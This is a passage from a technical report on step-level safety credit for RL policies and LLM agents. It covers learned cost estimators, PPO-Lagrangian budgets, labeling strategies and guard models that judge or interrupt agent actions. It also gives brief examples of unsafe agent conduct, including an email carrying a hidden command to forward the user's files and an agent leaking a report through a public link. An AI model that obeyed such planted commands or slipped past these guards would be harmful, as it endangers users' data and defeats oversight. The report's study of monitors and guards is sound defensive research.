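All three columns use the same forecasts, but the link gets the most blame only in the last one. That column's values are negative logarithms, like TraCeS's estimated costs. PRIME treats correct answers as positive, so the last column is its direct counterpart for safety.

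The approach has some support outside safety. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes research from 2022 in which reward models trained only on final outcomes learned to approximate feedback on individual steps.

Attention-based redistribution, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2024, takes even less compute. A reward model's attention weights control how much each token contributes to its final score. If the weights α_t sum to 1, token *t* is assigned α_t*C*(*y*) of the response's cost. But attention weights are never negative, so every token in a harmful answer is assigned some of the cost, even those in a sentence that warns the reader. The weights also reflect where the information used for the score appears, and a word that reveals the harm may come well after the harmful one.

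### Credit for long agent runs

Most of the evidence on credit assignment in agent runs concerns task success, not safety. The usual approach compares actions taken from the same or similar states in different runs. These comparisons are noisy because later actions also affect the outcome. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AdaStep*, therefore shrink each step's credit according to how much of the variation in outcomes comes from the action itself:

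$$w = \frac{\text{variance due to the action}}{\text{total variance}}$$

If the action accounts for a variance of 0.04 and later randomness for 0.12, the step's own credit gets a weight of 0.25. This weighted credit then adjusts the advantage of the whole run. The method improved three language models on simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments.

*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also mixes the two kinds of credit, but weights them by how improbable the agent's response was. The method had the highest average success rates in the paper's tests. For safety, this rule could fail when a model takes a harmful action confidently, because the action's credit would then come mostly from the whole run.

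*Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) has the language model reassess each action once the outcome is known. *TRCA* (2026) handles groups in which every run fails by scoring the steps against a written rubric and using these scores as the main training signal. This could also help when every run in a group is unsafe, though the rubric adds judgments that the outcome labels don't contain.

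Methods that work well for task success may not work well for safety, because an unsafe action can help complete the task. For example, an agent asked to get a report to a client could do so by creating a public link. A method that traces success to individual steps would then reward creating the link, which a safety method should penalize.

### Guards that judge each action

Safety researchers have mostly trained guard models on labels for single actions, so they don't have to trace an outcome back to its steps. *ToolSafe* (2026) defines the task as deciding before a tool call runs whether it is unsafe, given the user's request, the history and the tool descriptions.

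Labels of this kind are scarce, so Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, generate them. Their program writes an unsafe run around one planned risky action. It then keeps everything before that action and writes two safe endings, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it finds a safe alternative. The guard therefore sees safe and unsafe actions in the same context and can't rely on the topic or the tool. Zheng and colleagues compared the accuracy of several guards, and of the general model GPT-5.4, on whole runs and on single actions:

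| Model | Whole runs | Single actions |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG | 74.1% | 52.5% |
| ShieldAgent | 76.4% | 60.8% |
| TS-Guard, from *ToolSafe* | 71.5% | 84.0% |
| StepGuard | 83.0% | 84.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 81.3% |

The two columns use different benchmarks, so small differences between them mean little. But AgentDoG and ShieldAgent, which judge completed runs fairly well, are poor at judging single actions. Many of AgentDoG's errors come from flagging safe examples as unsafe. In a further analysis, it correctly classified 98.8% of unsafe examples but only 26.5% of safe ones.

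Deciding when a guard should intervene takes more than a correct label on the unsafe action. *StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) marks three points in each unsafe run: the first step at which the risk is visible, the step that breaks the rule, and the last step at which stopping the agent still prevents the harm. GPT-5.6 Luna, a language model, supplied these labels for training. Before the risk is visible, the guard earns +1 for letting the agent continue. Once the risk is visible but the agent hasn't yet broken the rule, the guard earns +1 for asking a question and +0.5 for stopping the agent. At the last step where the harm is still preventable, only stopping the agent earns a positive reward.

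Gu and colleagues then compare each decision only with other decisions on the same prefix, so a later mistake doesn't count against an earlier correct decision. The advantage is the decision's reward minus the average reward of the others. If one of four sampled verdicts stops the agent at the last preventable step and the other three let it continue, that verdict gets an advantage of +2 and the others get −0.67 each.

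They tested this against other ways to assign credit, starting from the same untrained guard:

| Credit for the guard's decisions | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs left alone |
|---|---|---|
| One advantage for the whole run | 31.5% | 73.4% |
| Step rewards compared across the whole task | 34.8% | 74.3% |
| GiGPO, which groups similar states | 38.3% | 79.7% |
| Comparison on the same prefix | 26.4% | 70.1% |

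Comparison on the same prefix let the fewest unsafe runs through but interrupted the most safe ones. It beat the single advantage by only 1.6 points on a measure that combines detection of unsafe runs with avoidance of false alarms, so part of its lead in safety comes from interrupting runs more readily. The full training method, which adds imitation of good verdicts and feedback on the guard's reasoning, did better on balance. It failed to stop 27.6% of unsafe runs in time and left 80.0% of safe runs uninterrupted.

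DreamGuard covers the approach to a violation as well. Like TraCeS, it summarizes the run with a recurrent network. One output estimates whether the proposed action is hazardous and another estimates the risk that has built up so far. For up to *K* steps before the first hazardous action at step *t*_haz, the training target for the second output is

$$y_t = \exp\Big(-\frac{t_{\text{haz}}-t-1}{\rho}\Big)$$

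With ρ = 2, the targets for the three steps before the hazard are 0.37, 0.61 and 1. They depend only on distance in time, so if the agent happens to check a calendar just before it creates the public link, that check gets a target of 1. The score can support an early warning, but it is poor evidence that a particular step contributed to the harm. Lin and colleagues report that DreamGuard intervened before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe runs in which risk built up gradually.

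*Agent Safety From Within* (Jiao and Anderson, 2026) is closer to this report's starting point because it trains on one label per run, and a run is labeled unsafe if any step is unsafe. A language model reads the complete run, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the model's internal state. Across six benchmarks, the classifier had an average F1 score of 80.7 out of 100, compared with 62.3 for the best existing guard. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, the respective scores were 62.6 and 61.1, so most of the advantage depended on training with data from the same benchmarks. One could get step credits by applying the classifier to each prefix of a run and taking the differences between successive scores. However, as with RCI's published loss, training only on complete runs leaves the earlier scores unconstrained.

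### Finding the step responsible for a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested directly whether language models can find the step that caused a failure. Their data set, Who&When, has 184 annotated failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together to answer a question. Three experts spent 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per failure, marking the responsible agent and step. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations and resolved disagreements on some of these through discussion.

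Zhang and colleagues define a *decisive error* as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. The definition is causal, but the experts applied it by reading the logs, without replaying the runs. It also assumes that once a mistake is corrected, all later actions are correct too. Taken literally, it could therefore pick out a harmless slip that came before the serious mistake. The experts had to use their judgment to avoid this.

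GPT-4o then looked for the decisive step in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that contained the mistake. The table gives the share of steps it identified correctly, with and without the right answer to the original question:

| Systems | Right answer given? | Random choice | Whole log | Step by step | Halving |
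|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by a program | yes | 19.1% | 12.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Generated by a program | no | 19.1% | 13.5% | 15.3% | 16.6% |
| Built by hand | yes | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.0% | 6.9% |
| Built by hand | no | 4.2% | 3.5% | 8.8% | 6.9% |

Reading step by step was the best method for finding the right step, but its accuracy averaged only 14.2%, compared with 11.6% for random choice. The model was much better at naming the responsible agent, with 53.5% for the best method and about 21% for random choice. Accuracy fell as logs grew longer and was close to zero for logs of 93 to 130 steps. It was easier to get within five steps of the right one. Reading the whole log did this in 43% of cases on the hand-built systems, which could still save an engineer time.

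On those systems, identifying the agent first and then checking only that agent's steps raised accuracy from 7.9% to 12.3% but took more computation. Using OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, to read step by step also helped, reaching 13.8%, although another reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, did worse than GPT-4o.

These models are well over a year old, so current ones may do better. Later work includes RAFFLES, a 2025 method for attributing faults through reasoning, which *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) cites. GPT-5.4 scored much higher, at 81.3%, on single actions in Zheng and colleagues' tests, but that task is easier because the model only has to judge whether one given action is unsafe. In Who&When, a model has to find which of up to 130 steps caused the failure. The failures in Who&When are also failures to answer a question.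 A forbidden payment might be easier to locate than a flaw in reasoning, and harm that builds up over several steps might be harder.

### How agent runs differ from driving

An agent's actions are often harmful only in combination, as with the loose load carried at high speed. The relevant context may even lie outside the conversation. Jiao and Anderson built pairs of runs with identical messages and actions, differing only in the description of the called tool. The outputs of three guard models ranked the unsafe run higher no more often than chance, although the guards' internal readings ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. A step's input should therefore include the tool descriptions and permissions. The same problem arises when an image and a question are harmless separately but harmful together. *SafeGRPO* (2025) trains a model to give separate safety verdicts on the image, the text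 and their combination.

The most important step may also be a harmless-looking instruction early in the run. Suppose an agent opens an email that contains a hidden command to forward the user's files, and the risk rises from 0.02 to 0.60. Opening the email was normal. The rise comes from the tool's output, so it counts as an outside event, like the patch of ice on the road. Training the agent to avoid email would be wrong, because the decision to correct is the later one to obey the command. Gu and colleagues' guard must cite the earliest record that supports its verdict, so that the origin of the risk stays visible.

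*Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) addresses harm that can result from something the agent failed to do. For example, an agent may delete a customer's account as requested but never send a notice that the law requires. Every recorded action is allowed, but the run is unsafe. One could assign the credit to the last step at which the agent could still have sent the notice, but only if the labeler specifies what the agent was required to do.

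Replay is much easier for text than for cars. The prefix is the complete state of a response, so the model can continue from any point any number of times. Agent runs are harder to repeat on live systems, because an email stays sent and a payment may be hard to reverse. Zheng and colleagues use a simulator to produce the tools' outputs, so their results depend on how realistic the simulator is. Gu and colleagues avoid the problem when they train their guard, because it can judge a recorded action many times without anyone executing the action again. However, the recording doesn't show how the agent would have responded to the guard's question. Finding out requires running the agent again in a copy of the system where emails and payments have no real effect.

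## Collect labels and train a policy on the estimated costs

An engineer can use step credits to examine a recorded run without training anything further. Training a policy on them is harder because they go out of date as the policy changes, so RLSF and TraCeS keep collecting labels during training.

### One round of training

Low and colleagues set out the order of work for TraCeS, and RLSF follows nearly the same one:

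1. Run the current policy and store the episodes.
2. Once enough episodes have accumulated, choose some of them for labeling.
3. Collect safety labels for the chosen episodes and add them to the earlier labels.
4. Refit the estimator on old and new labels together.
5. Compute an estimated cost for every step of the current episodes, including the unlabeled ones.
6. Compare the average total cost with the allowed total, and adjust the weight on cost.
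7. Update the critics, which predict future reward and future cost, and then the policy.

Because of the fifth step, the labeler needs to label only some of the episodes. On HalfCheetah, 10 million training steps make 10,000 episodes, and TraCeS used labels for an average of 2,749 of them. TraCeS waits for at least 20 newly chosen episodes before refitting the estimator. It keeps the old labels in the training data because a network trained only on recent episodes tends to forget what it learned from earlier ones.

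The costs should come from the latest estimator. This happens automatically in RLSF and TraCeS because they update the policy only on fresh episodes. An algorithm that reuses old steps has to recompute their costs after every refit. Low and Kumar could store step scores with the recorded steps only because they never changed their safety model during policy training.

This loop does not make the early episodes safe. Low and colleagues acknowledge that TraCeS can behave unsafely until the estimator and the policy stabilize, so the first rounds should be run in a simulator or under close supervision.

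### How PPO-Lagrangian sets a price on cost

RLSF and TraCeS both update the policy with PPO-Lagrangian. Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used it as a baseline for Safety Gym, their set of simulated robot tasks. It replaces the constraint with a penalty whose weight λ, the *Lagrange multiplier*, changes during training:

$$\max_\theta\ \min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ J_R(\pi_\theta) - \lambda\,\big[J_C(\pi_\theta) - b\big]$$

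Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, *J*_R and *J*_C are the expected total reward and cost, and *b* is the allowed total cost. The policy's parameters move in the direction that raises this expression, and λ moves in the direction that lowers it. With a step size η, the simplest update for λ is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - b)\big)$$

The multiplier λ rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls it a learned price of constraint violation. Training evaluates each action by a combined advantage, *A*_R − λ*A*_C. Suppose cutting in brings 2 more reward and 0.5 more cost than the policy's usual behavior in that state. At λ = 1 the combined advantage is +1.5, so training makes cutting in more likely. At λ = 10 it is −3, so cutting in becomes less likely. Proximal policy optimization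 (PPO) also limits how far one update can change the policy. In TraCeS, an action adds no further gain to the training objective during an update once its probability has changed by 20% in the favored direction.

On the 18 constrained tasks in Safety Gym, PPO-Lagrangian reduced the average cost above the limit to 2.6% of ordinary PPO's, but kept only 24% of the reward. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which calculates its penalty from scratch at every update, kept 78% of the reward but also 59% of the excess cost. PPO-Lagrangian is therefore the better of the two when the limit matters. However, it earned almost no reward with Doggo, the four-legged robot, so a method that learns costs from labels may fail on such a robot even if its cost estimates are perfect.

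PPO-Lagrangian adjusts λ too late. Because λ adds up past excesses over the cost limit, it peaks just as the cost returns to the limit. The policy then becomes too cautious, λ slowly falls, and the cost rises above the limit again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces these swings by adding two terms to the update, one for the current excess and one for how fast it is changing. It also makes the controller insensitive to the relative scales of reward and cost, which helps with learned costs because their scale is often arbitrary.

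*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a later benchmark, confirms that PPO-Lagrangian oscillates more visibly than CPO, and that the PID version becomes strongly unsafe less often while earning similar reward. In Low and colleagues' tests with true costs, the PID version exceeded the threshold on one of the twelve tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on five. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them. Refitting the cost estimator is one such disturbance, because it changes the estimated costs even if the policy stays the same. A more responsive controller may therefore help when training on estimated costs, but Low and colleagues ran TraCeS only with PPO-Lagrangian.

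### Why the policy and the cost critic need the estimator's memory

TraCeS's estimated cost for a step depends on the state, the action and *h*, the estimator's summary of the episode so far. Suppose a robot with a speeding budget reaches the same fast state in different episodes. In half of them, the budget is untouched and the expected remaining cost is 0. In the other half, the budget is almost gone and the expected remaining cost is 4.

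A cost critic that receives only the state would predict 2 in both cases. Whatever the robot did next, its actions would look 2 better than expected in the first kind of episode and 2 worse in the second. The policy would be updated as if the actions caused these differences, although they come from the history. A critic that also receives *h* can predict 0 and 4. The policy also receives *h*, so the robot's speed can depend on the remaining budget.

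The reward critic doesn't need *h* in these tasks because the reward depends only on the current state and action. Low and colleagues found that adding *h* made no material difference.

The policy can't act without *h*, so the deployed robot has to run the estimator's encoder alongside it. One reason to refit in batches is that refitting the encoder may change *h* for the same history, so the policy has to adapt to new inputs as well as new costs.

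### From a required safe rate to a cost budget

PPO-Lagrangian needs an allowed total *b*. RLSF receives the true threshold, but a TraCeS user doesn't know it and instead chooses *d*, the share of episodes that must be safe. If Ψ(τ) is 1 for a safe episode and 0 for an unsafe one, the requirement is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[\Psi(\tau)] \ge d$$

During training, TraCeS replaces Ψ with the estimator's probability *p̂* that the episode contains no violation. This is the product of the step factors *q*ₜ, whereas PPO-Lagrangian needs a sum. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, but the average is then in the wrong place. Jensen's inequality deals with this. The logarithm curve bends downwards, so the logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms:

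$$\log \mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat p] \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \hat p] \ =\ \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \log q_t\Big]$$

If the right-hand side is at least log *d*, the left-hand side must be too. With the estimated cost c̃ₜ = −log *q*ₜ, a sufficient condition is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \tilde c_t\Big] \le -\log d$$

This is an ordinary CMDP constraint. For *d* = 0.9, the allowed total is 0.105. Low and Kumar had already used the same conversion in 2024.

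The new condition can be much stricter than the original. Suppose 95% of a policy's episodes score 0.999 and the other 5% score *e*⁻⁷, which is what one step at TraCeS's lower limit produces. The average score is 0.949, which is above 0.9. But each unsafe episode has a cost of 7, so the average cost is 0.351, more than three times the allowed total. To stay within that total, only about 1.5% of episodes could be unsafe, so a designer who asks for 90% safe episodes is in effect asking for 98.5%.

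The strictness depends on how confident the estimator is. If it scored the unsafe episodes 0.05 instead, about 3.5% of them would be acceptable. Ordinary steps also use up the allowance. In a 1,000-step episode, even a factor of 0.9999 per step adds up to a cost of 0.100.

Low and colleagues tested four values of *d* with 1,000 labeled episodes per run. The table adds the share of unsafe episodes that the example above would permit.

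| Required safe rate *d* | Allowed total | Unsafe episodes permitted | True cost, Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.1% | 20.4 | 18.0 | 19.6 | 20.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 1.5% | 16.3 | 18.0 | 23.0 | 21.4 |
| 0.8 | 0.223 | 3.2% | 20.5 | 26.7 | 24.1 | 24.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 9.9% | 27.3 | 49.1 | 30.5 | 41.0 |

Costs exceeded the hidden threshold of 25 on every task when *d* was 0.5. Changing *d* from 0.99 to 0.9 changes the allowed total by a factor of ten but hardly affected the costs, so *d* is a coarse setting in practice. When Low and colleagues raised the hidden threshold to 50 and changed the labels to match, TraCeS's average cost stayed below 50 on all four tasks they tested.

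### What the conversion guarantees

Low and colleagues also prove a limit on the gap between the two sides of Jensen's inequality. If every episode scores at least ε, then

$$\log \mathbb{E}[\hat p] - \mathbb{E}[\log \hat p] \ \le\ \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

In the example, the true gap is 0.30, but the bound is about 28,000 when ε = *e*⁻⁷. TraCeS's lower limit applies to each step, so for a 1,000-step episode the only guaranteed value of ε is *e*⁻⁷⁰⁰⁰, and 1/(2ε²) has about 6,080 digits. Low and colleagues describe the bound as a worst-case diagnostic, but at this size it can't help a designer predict how cautious the policy will be.

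They expect the gap to shrink as the estimator becomes more stable and the variance of *p̂* falls, which is only partly right. In the example, the variance comes from real differences between safe and unsafe episodes, and a more confident estimator would widen the gap. The gap closes when nearly all of the policy's episodes are safe.

More importantly, the caution is relative to the estimator's scores, not to how safe the drives actually are. Suppose the policy learns to use the hard shoulder and does so unsafely in 20% of its drives. If the labeled data include no unsafe drives of this kind, the estimator may score every drive at 0.999. The average cost is then 0.001, and the policy satisfies the constraint for *d* = 0.9 although only 80% of its drives are safe. Jensen's inequality does not protect against this error, but new labels do if they cover such drives.

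The guarantee also holds only for undiscounted costs. If the constraint used TraCeS's discount factor of 0.99, a policy could meet the allowance of 0.105 even if every episode contained a violation with a cost of 7 after step 418. An implementation should therefore update λ from undiscounted totals, even if its critics use a discount.

### Which episodes to label

The simplest way to choose episodes for labeling is to sample them at random. The labeler then sees what the policy usually does, but late in training most of the sampled episodes may resemble ones that already have labels.

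RLSF selects unfamiliar episodes instead. It uses SimHash, which multiplies each state by a fixed random matrix and keeps only the signs of the results, so that similar states get the same string of pluses and minuses. RLSF counts how often each string has appeared in labeled episodes, and sends an episode to the labeler if at least a set number of its states have strings with a count of zero. The paper's text describes this test correctly, but the published pseudocode reverses it and would select familiar states. The signs also don't depend on the overall size of the readings, so doubling every reading in a familiar state gives another state that counts as familiar.

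*Entropy sampling* picks the episodes whose steps the classifier is least certain about, where its predicted probabilities are close to one half. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies such criteria to single steps and, after each episode, requests feedback only on the most uncertain ones. This saves effort if the labeler can judge a step in isolation, which isn't possible for a rule about a budget.

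Chirra and colleagues compared these methods with about 2,000 labeled episodes on one task and about 4,000 on another. Entropy sampling did better than random sampling, and novelty sampling did better than both. Requesting many labels early and fewer later, in proportion to 1/*t* in round *t*, also beat an even schedule, though these comparisons had only three runs each. Novelty sampling produces a falling schedule by itself because fewer episodes contain new states as training goes on. In a further test, the classifier was less accurate on novel episodes than on familiar ones, which supports the reasoning behind novelty sampling.

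TraCeS uses the uncertainty that its estimator outputs for each step. It ranks episodes by the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation of the episode's estimated cost divided by its mean:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\sqrt{\sum_t \mathrm{Var}[\tilde c_t]}}{\sum_t \mathbb{E}[\tilde c_t]}$$

This score is high when a few uncertain steps account for most of the cost. With σₜ = 1, an episode whose cost lies in a single step has a CV of 1.31, while an episode with the same cost spread evenly over 100 steps has a CV of 0.13.

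An episode can have a high CV even when its label is hardly in doubt. An episode with an estimated cost of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.013 is almost certainly safe, yet its CV is 1.3. Another with an estimated cost of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.35 could easily be safe or unsafe, but its CV is only 0.5. Selecting episodes by CV would send the first to the labeler, whereas selecting by entropy would favor the second.

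Low and colleagues compared CV with random choice at 1,000 labeled episodes per run. With CV, the average cost stayed below 25 on all twelve tasks. With random choice, it exceeded 25 on two of them, Hopper (31.1, compared with 18.0 for CV) and BallRun (30.8, compared with 24.3 for CV). The BallRun result is more convincing because the difference is 2.7 times the standard error. On Hopper it is only 1.6 times the standard error, because the runs with random choice varied widely.

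CV also earned more reward than random choice on ten of the twelve tasks, mostly by small amounts. Random choice had the lower cost on five tasks, including Point Circle 2, where it also had the higher reward. The choice of episodes therefore matters on some tasks, but random sampling is a reasonable default. Low and colleagues didn't test novelty sampling in TraCeS, so it is unclear whether CV or novelty sampling is better.

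### How many episodes, and how many labels in each

A set of 1,000 labeled episodes can contain far more than 1,000 labels. At TraCeS's usual spacing of one label every 20 steps, a 1,000-step episode has 50 labels, so 1,000 such episodes have 50,000. The published counts also exclude the labels used to pretrain the estimator on existing recordings.

If violations are permanent, a reviewer can determine all 50 labels by identifying the 20-step interval in which the episode first became unsafe, or answering "never". This is easy when the reviewer is watching for a fall, but enforcing a hidden budget would require keeping a running count.

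The main experiments used between about 2,600 and 8,800 labeled episodes per run. Using only 1,000 lowered TraCeS's reward by up to 16% on eleven of the twelve tasks and by 25% on Walker2d. With the same number of episodes, the Cost-Threshold baseline stayed below the threshold on only two tasks. On Walker2d, TraCeS's reward was 1,657 with 1,000 episodes, 2,211 with about 5,700 and 2,329 with 10,000, so most of the benefit came from the first few thousand episodes.

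Low and colleagues then fixed the number of episodes at 1,000 and reduced the number of labels per episode. Each entry gives the average true cost, followed by the reward.

| Labels per 1,000-step episode | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 (every 20 steps) | 16.3 / 2,522 | 21.3 / 2,086 | 18.0 / 1,426 | 22.6 / 1,657 |
| 25 (every 40 steps) | 14.3 / 2,766 | 28.3 / 2,131 | 24.5 / 1,505 | 29.6 / 1,398 |
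| 10 (every 100 steps) | 14.0 / 2,803 | 22.6 / 1,991 | 26.3 / 1,502 | 28.0 / 1,380 |

Four of the eight results with sparser labels exceed 25, each by about one standard error or less. The clearest loss is in Walker2d's reward. On Ant, fewer labels gave better results on both measures, and the difference in reward is unlikely to be due to chance. Low and colleagues don't explain it. At least in this range, the spacing of labels matters less than one might expect.

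The test is harder when each episode has only a single label at the end. Low and colleagues used 5,000 episodes for this test, and the table compares the results with those from 1,000 episodes with checkpoint labels.

| Task | 1,000 episodes with checkpoint labels | 5,000 episodes with one final label each |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 16.3 / 2,522 | 16.6 / 2,519 |
| HalfCheetah | 21.3 / 2,086 | 50.8 / 1,530 |
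| AntRun | 23.0 / 494 | 26.6 / 518 |
| CarRun | 21.4 / 566 | 6.2 / 511 |

The two are equivalent on Ant. The AntRun result is above the threshold by less than one standard error. The HalfCheetah result is clearly worse, and it varied widely between runs (standard deviation 51.6). Terminal-only labels can therefore work, but not reliably.

Final labels take less of the labeler's time if most of it goes to assigning labels, because there are 5,000 of them, compared with 40,000 to 50,000 checkpoint labels. But if most of the time goes to watching the recordings, checkpoint labels are faster to collect. At 30 seconds per recording, the 1,000 episodes with checkpoint labels take about 8 hours to watch, compared with about 42 hours for the 5,000 episodes with final labels.

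Pretraining helped but wasn't essential. When TraCeS started from a random estimator, it still stayed below the threshold on all four tasks tested, but it earned 2% to 18% less reward than in the main experiments. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) follows a similar plan, using comparisons between episodes. It trains a cost model on existing data, then requests relatively few labels while the policy learns. It still used 20,000 queries in total on each benchmark, which can be more than a small team could answer.

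### What wrong labels do

In another test with 1,000 episodes, Low and colleagues flipped each checkpoint label with a fixed probability, including the labels for pretraining.

| Wrong labels | Ant | Hopper | AntRun | CarRun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 16.3 / 2,522 | 18.0 / 1,426 | 23.0 / 494 | 21.4 / 566 |
| 5% | 15.9 / 2,607 | 33.9 / 1,344 | 21.0 / 468 | 17.8 / 544 |
| 10% | 24.4 / 2,293 | 27.3 / 1,373 | 18.8 / 364 | 11.7 / 532 |
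| 20% | 17.2 / 2,346 | 49.0 / 1,310 | 25.8 / 310 | 27.4 / 457 |

The TraCeS paper concludes that the method is robust up to 10% noise. That holds for three of the four tasks, but on Hopper the average cost was well above the threshold at 5% noise. At 20%, the average cost exceeded the threshold on three of the tasks. Individual runs could fail even where the average cost stayed low. On Ant, for example, the standard deviation at 20% was 18.9, larger than the average.

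Low and colleagues attribute the loss of reward to a wider Jensen gap. A simpler possible cause is that wrong labels make the constraint impossible to meet. If 20% of labels are wrong, an estimator that fits them well gives even a perfectly safe episode a score of 0.8, because such an episode is labeled "safe" only 80% of the time. Its estimated cost is then 0.22, which exceeds the allowance of 0.105, so λ keeps rising under any policy and reward counts for less and less. This would fit AntRun, where the reward fell by more than a third.

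If that is the problem, a designer can correct for it by requiring a rate of *labels* instead of a rate of safe episodes. With a share η of wrong labels, a policy whose true safe rate is *d* gets "safe" labels at the rate

$$d' = d\,(1-\eta) + (1-d)\,\eta$$

For *d* = 0.9 and η = 0.2 this is 0.74, which raises the allowance to 0.30, so a perfectly safe policy satisfies the constraint. Low and colleagues didn't test this correction, and it assumes that errors are equally common on safe and unsafe episodes.

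Real errors may also do more damage than these random flips. With 50 labels per episode, a stray "unsafe" among many "safe" labels is a mistake, since a violation can't be undone, and the estimator can average such mistakes out. But a reviewer who overlooks a violation at step 300 will probably mislabel every later checkpoint, and errors that agree with one another are harder to average out. RCI's tests with flipped whole-episode labels are closer to human error in this respect.

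### How to spend a fixed labeling budget

Suppose a team has a reviewer who can watch 1,000 episodes. The team must first decide what to ask about each one. If violations are permanent and visible, the reviewer should note when the first one occurs, because this takes little extra time and provides all the checkpoint labels. If the reviewer can only judge the episode as a whole, the HalfCheetah result suggests that even 5,000 episodes may not be enough on some tasks.

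Part of the labeling budget should go to existing recordings, if there are any, so that the estimator is useful before the policy starts to learn. These recordings need to include both safe and unsafe episodes. It is also worth labeling about 50 of them twice, without showing the reviewer the first answer. If errors are independent and equally common on both kinds of episode, a 10% error rate means the two labels disagree on 18% of the repeats. If they disagree much more often, the team should clarify the labeling rule before collecting more labels.

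Most of the remaining labels should be collected early in training. Under the 1/*t* schedule, labeling 1,000 episodes over 20 rounds would put 278 in the first round, 28 in the tenth and 14 in the last. About a tenth of the total should be a random sample of the policy's episodes, concentrated near the end, because episodes chosen for their novelty or uncertainty don't show how often the policy is safe. If 90 of 100 random episodes are safe, the estimated safe rate is 90% with a standard error of 3 points. For choosing the other episodes, CV is convenient in TraCeS because the estimator already computes the values required. Novelty sampling is better supported by the evidence for RLSF.

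A safe rate of 0.9 is a reasonable starting point, and tuning it can wait until the random sample shows that the policy takes too many risks or is too cautious. Any leftover money is probably better spent on more episodes than on closer checkpoints. These figures are for a single training run, and the results above vary considerably from run to run. A team that trains several policies can pretrain each new estimator on the labels from earlier runs to avoid paying for 1,000 episodes every time.

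## Check the step scores and recognise when they are wrong

The easiest way to check an estimator is to hold back some labeled episodes and compare its predictions with their labels. TraCeS's estimators got 89% to 97% of such labels right before policy training began. Low and colleagues give these figures only for reference, and they don't test the step credits. A model can get every episode label right and still assign blame to the wrong steps. Both models of the drive C F X got every label right, but one assigned the blame to the cut-in and the other to the close following.

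### Why accuracy on episodes says little about steps

Under the any-unsafe-step rule, a model calls an episode unsafe if it flags at least one step. Let *r* be the share of forbidden steps that it flags and *s* the share of allowed steps that it clears. Vanwinckelen (2017), in *Towards Declarative Statistical Inference*, building on earlier work with colleagues, derived how often such a model labels a whole bag correctly. For an episode with *n* allowed and *m* forbidden steps,

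$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{safe}) = s^n, \qquad P(\text{correct} \mid \text{unsafe}) = 1 - s^n(1-r)^m$$

Vanwinckelen's example compares two models on two data sets that differ only in the length of their episodes. In both sets, half the episodes are unsafe and one step in seven is forbidden.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden steps flagged (*r*) | 90% | 20% |
| Allowed steps cleared (*s*) | 20% | 70% |
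| Accuracy on steps | 30% | 63% |
| Accuracy on episodes: safe ones have 5 steps, unsafe ones 2 | 49% | 30% |
| Accuracy on episodes: safe ones have 1 step, unsafe ones 6 | 60% | 78% |

Model B is more than twice as accurate on steps, but someone who chose by episode accuracy on the first data set would pick model A. The formulas assume that steps are independent. *SafeMIL* (2025), which applies multiple-instance learning to safe imitation, also describes the members of a bag as neither dependent nor ordered. The steps of an episode are both dependent and ordered, so the percentages would change on real drives, but dependence gives no reason to expect step accuracy and episode accuracy to rise and fall together. Vanwinckelen also found in experiments that the two were not strongly correlated.

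The gap between episode-level and step-level performance is largest when unsafe episodes contain many violations. If each has 50 forbidden steps, a model that flags only 5% of them, with no false alarms, still labels 92% of these episodes correctly. *Rethinking Multiple Instance Learning* (2024) points out that a bag classifier can succeed by recognizing one easy positive member, after which training does not reward it for finding the others. Work on medical images, such as *Sm* (2024), therefore treats classifying the bag and locating its positive members as separate tasks.

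Step accuracy can be misleading when forbidden steps are rare. If one step in 400 is forbidden, a model that flags nothing is right on 99.75% of steps. Recall and precision are more useful. Recall is the share of forbidden steps that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged steps that are forbidden.

### Compare the credits with a known true cost

A simulator offers the most direct test, because the tester can compare the estimator's credits with the true costs step by step. Low and colleagues did this with two localization ratios. The first measures how much credit falls on harmless steps:

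$$R_0 = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\tilde c_t \mid C_t = 0]}{\mathbb{E}[\tilde c_t]}$$

Here c̃ₜ is the estimated cost and *C*ₜ the true one. A value of 1 means that harmless steps get as much credit as the average step, and 0 means that they get none. The second ratio compares credit around the threshold crossing, at step *t\**, with the average for the whole episode:

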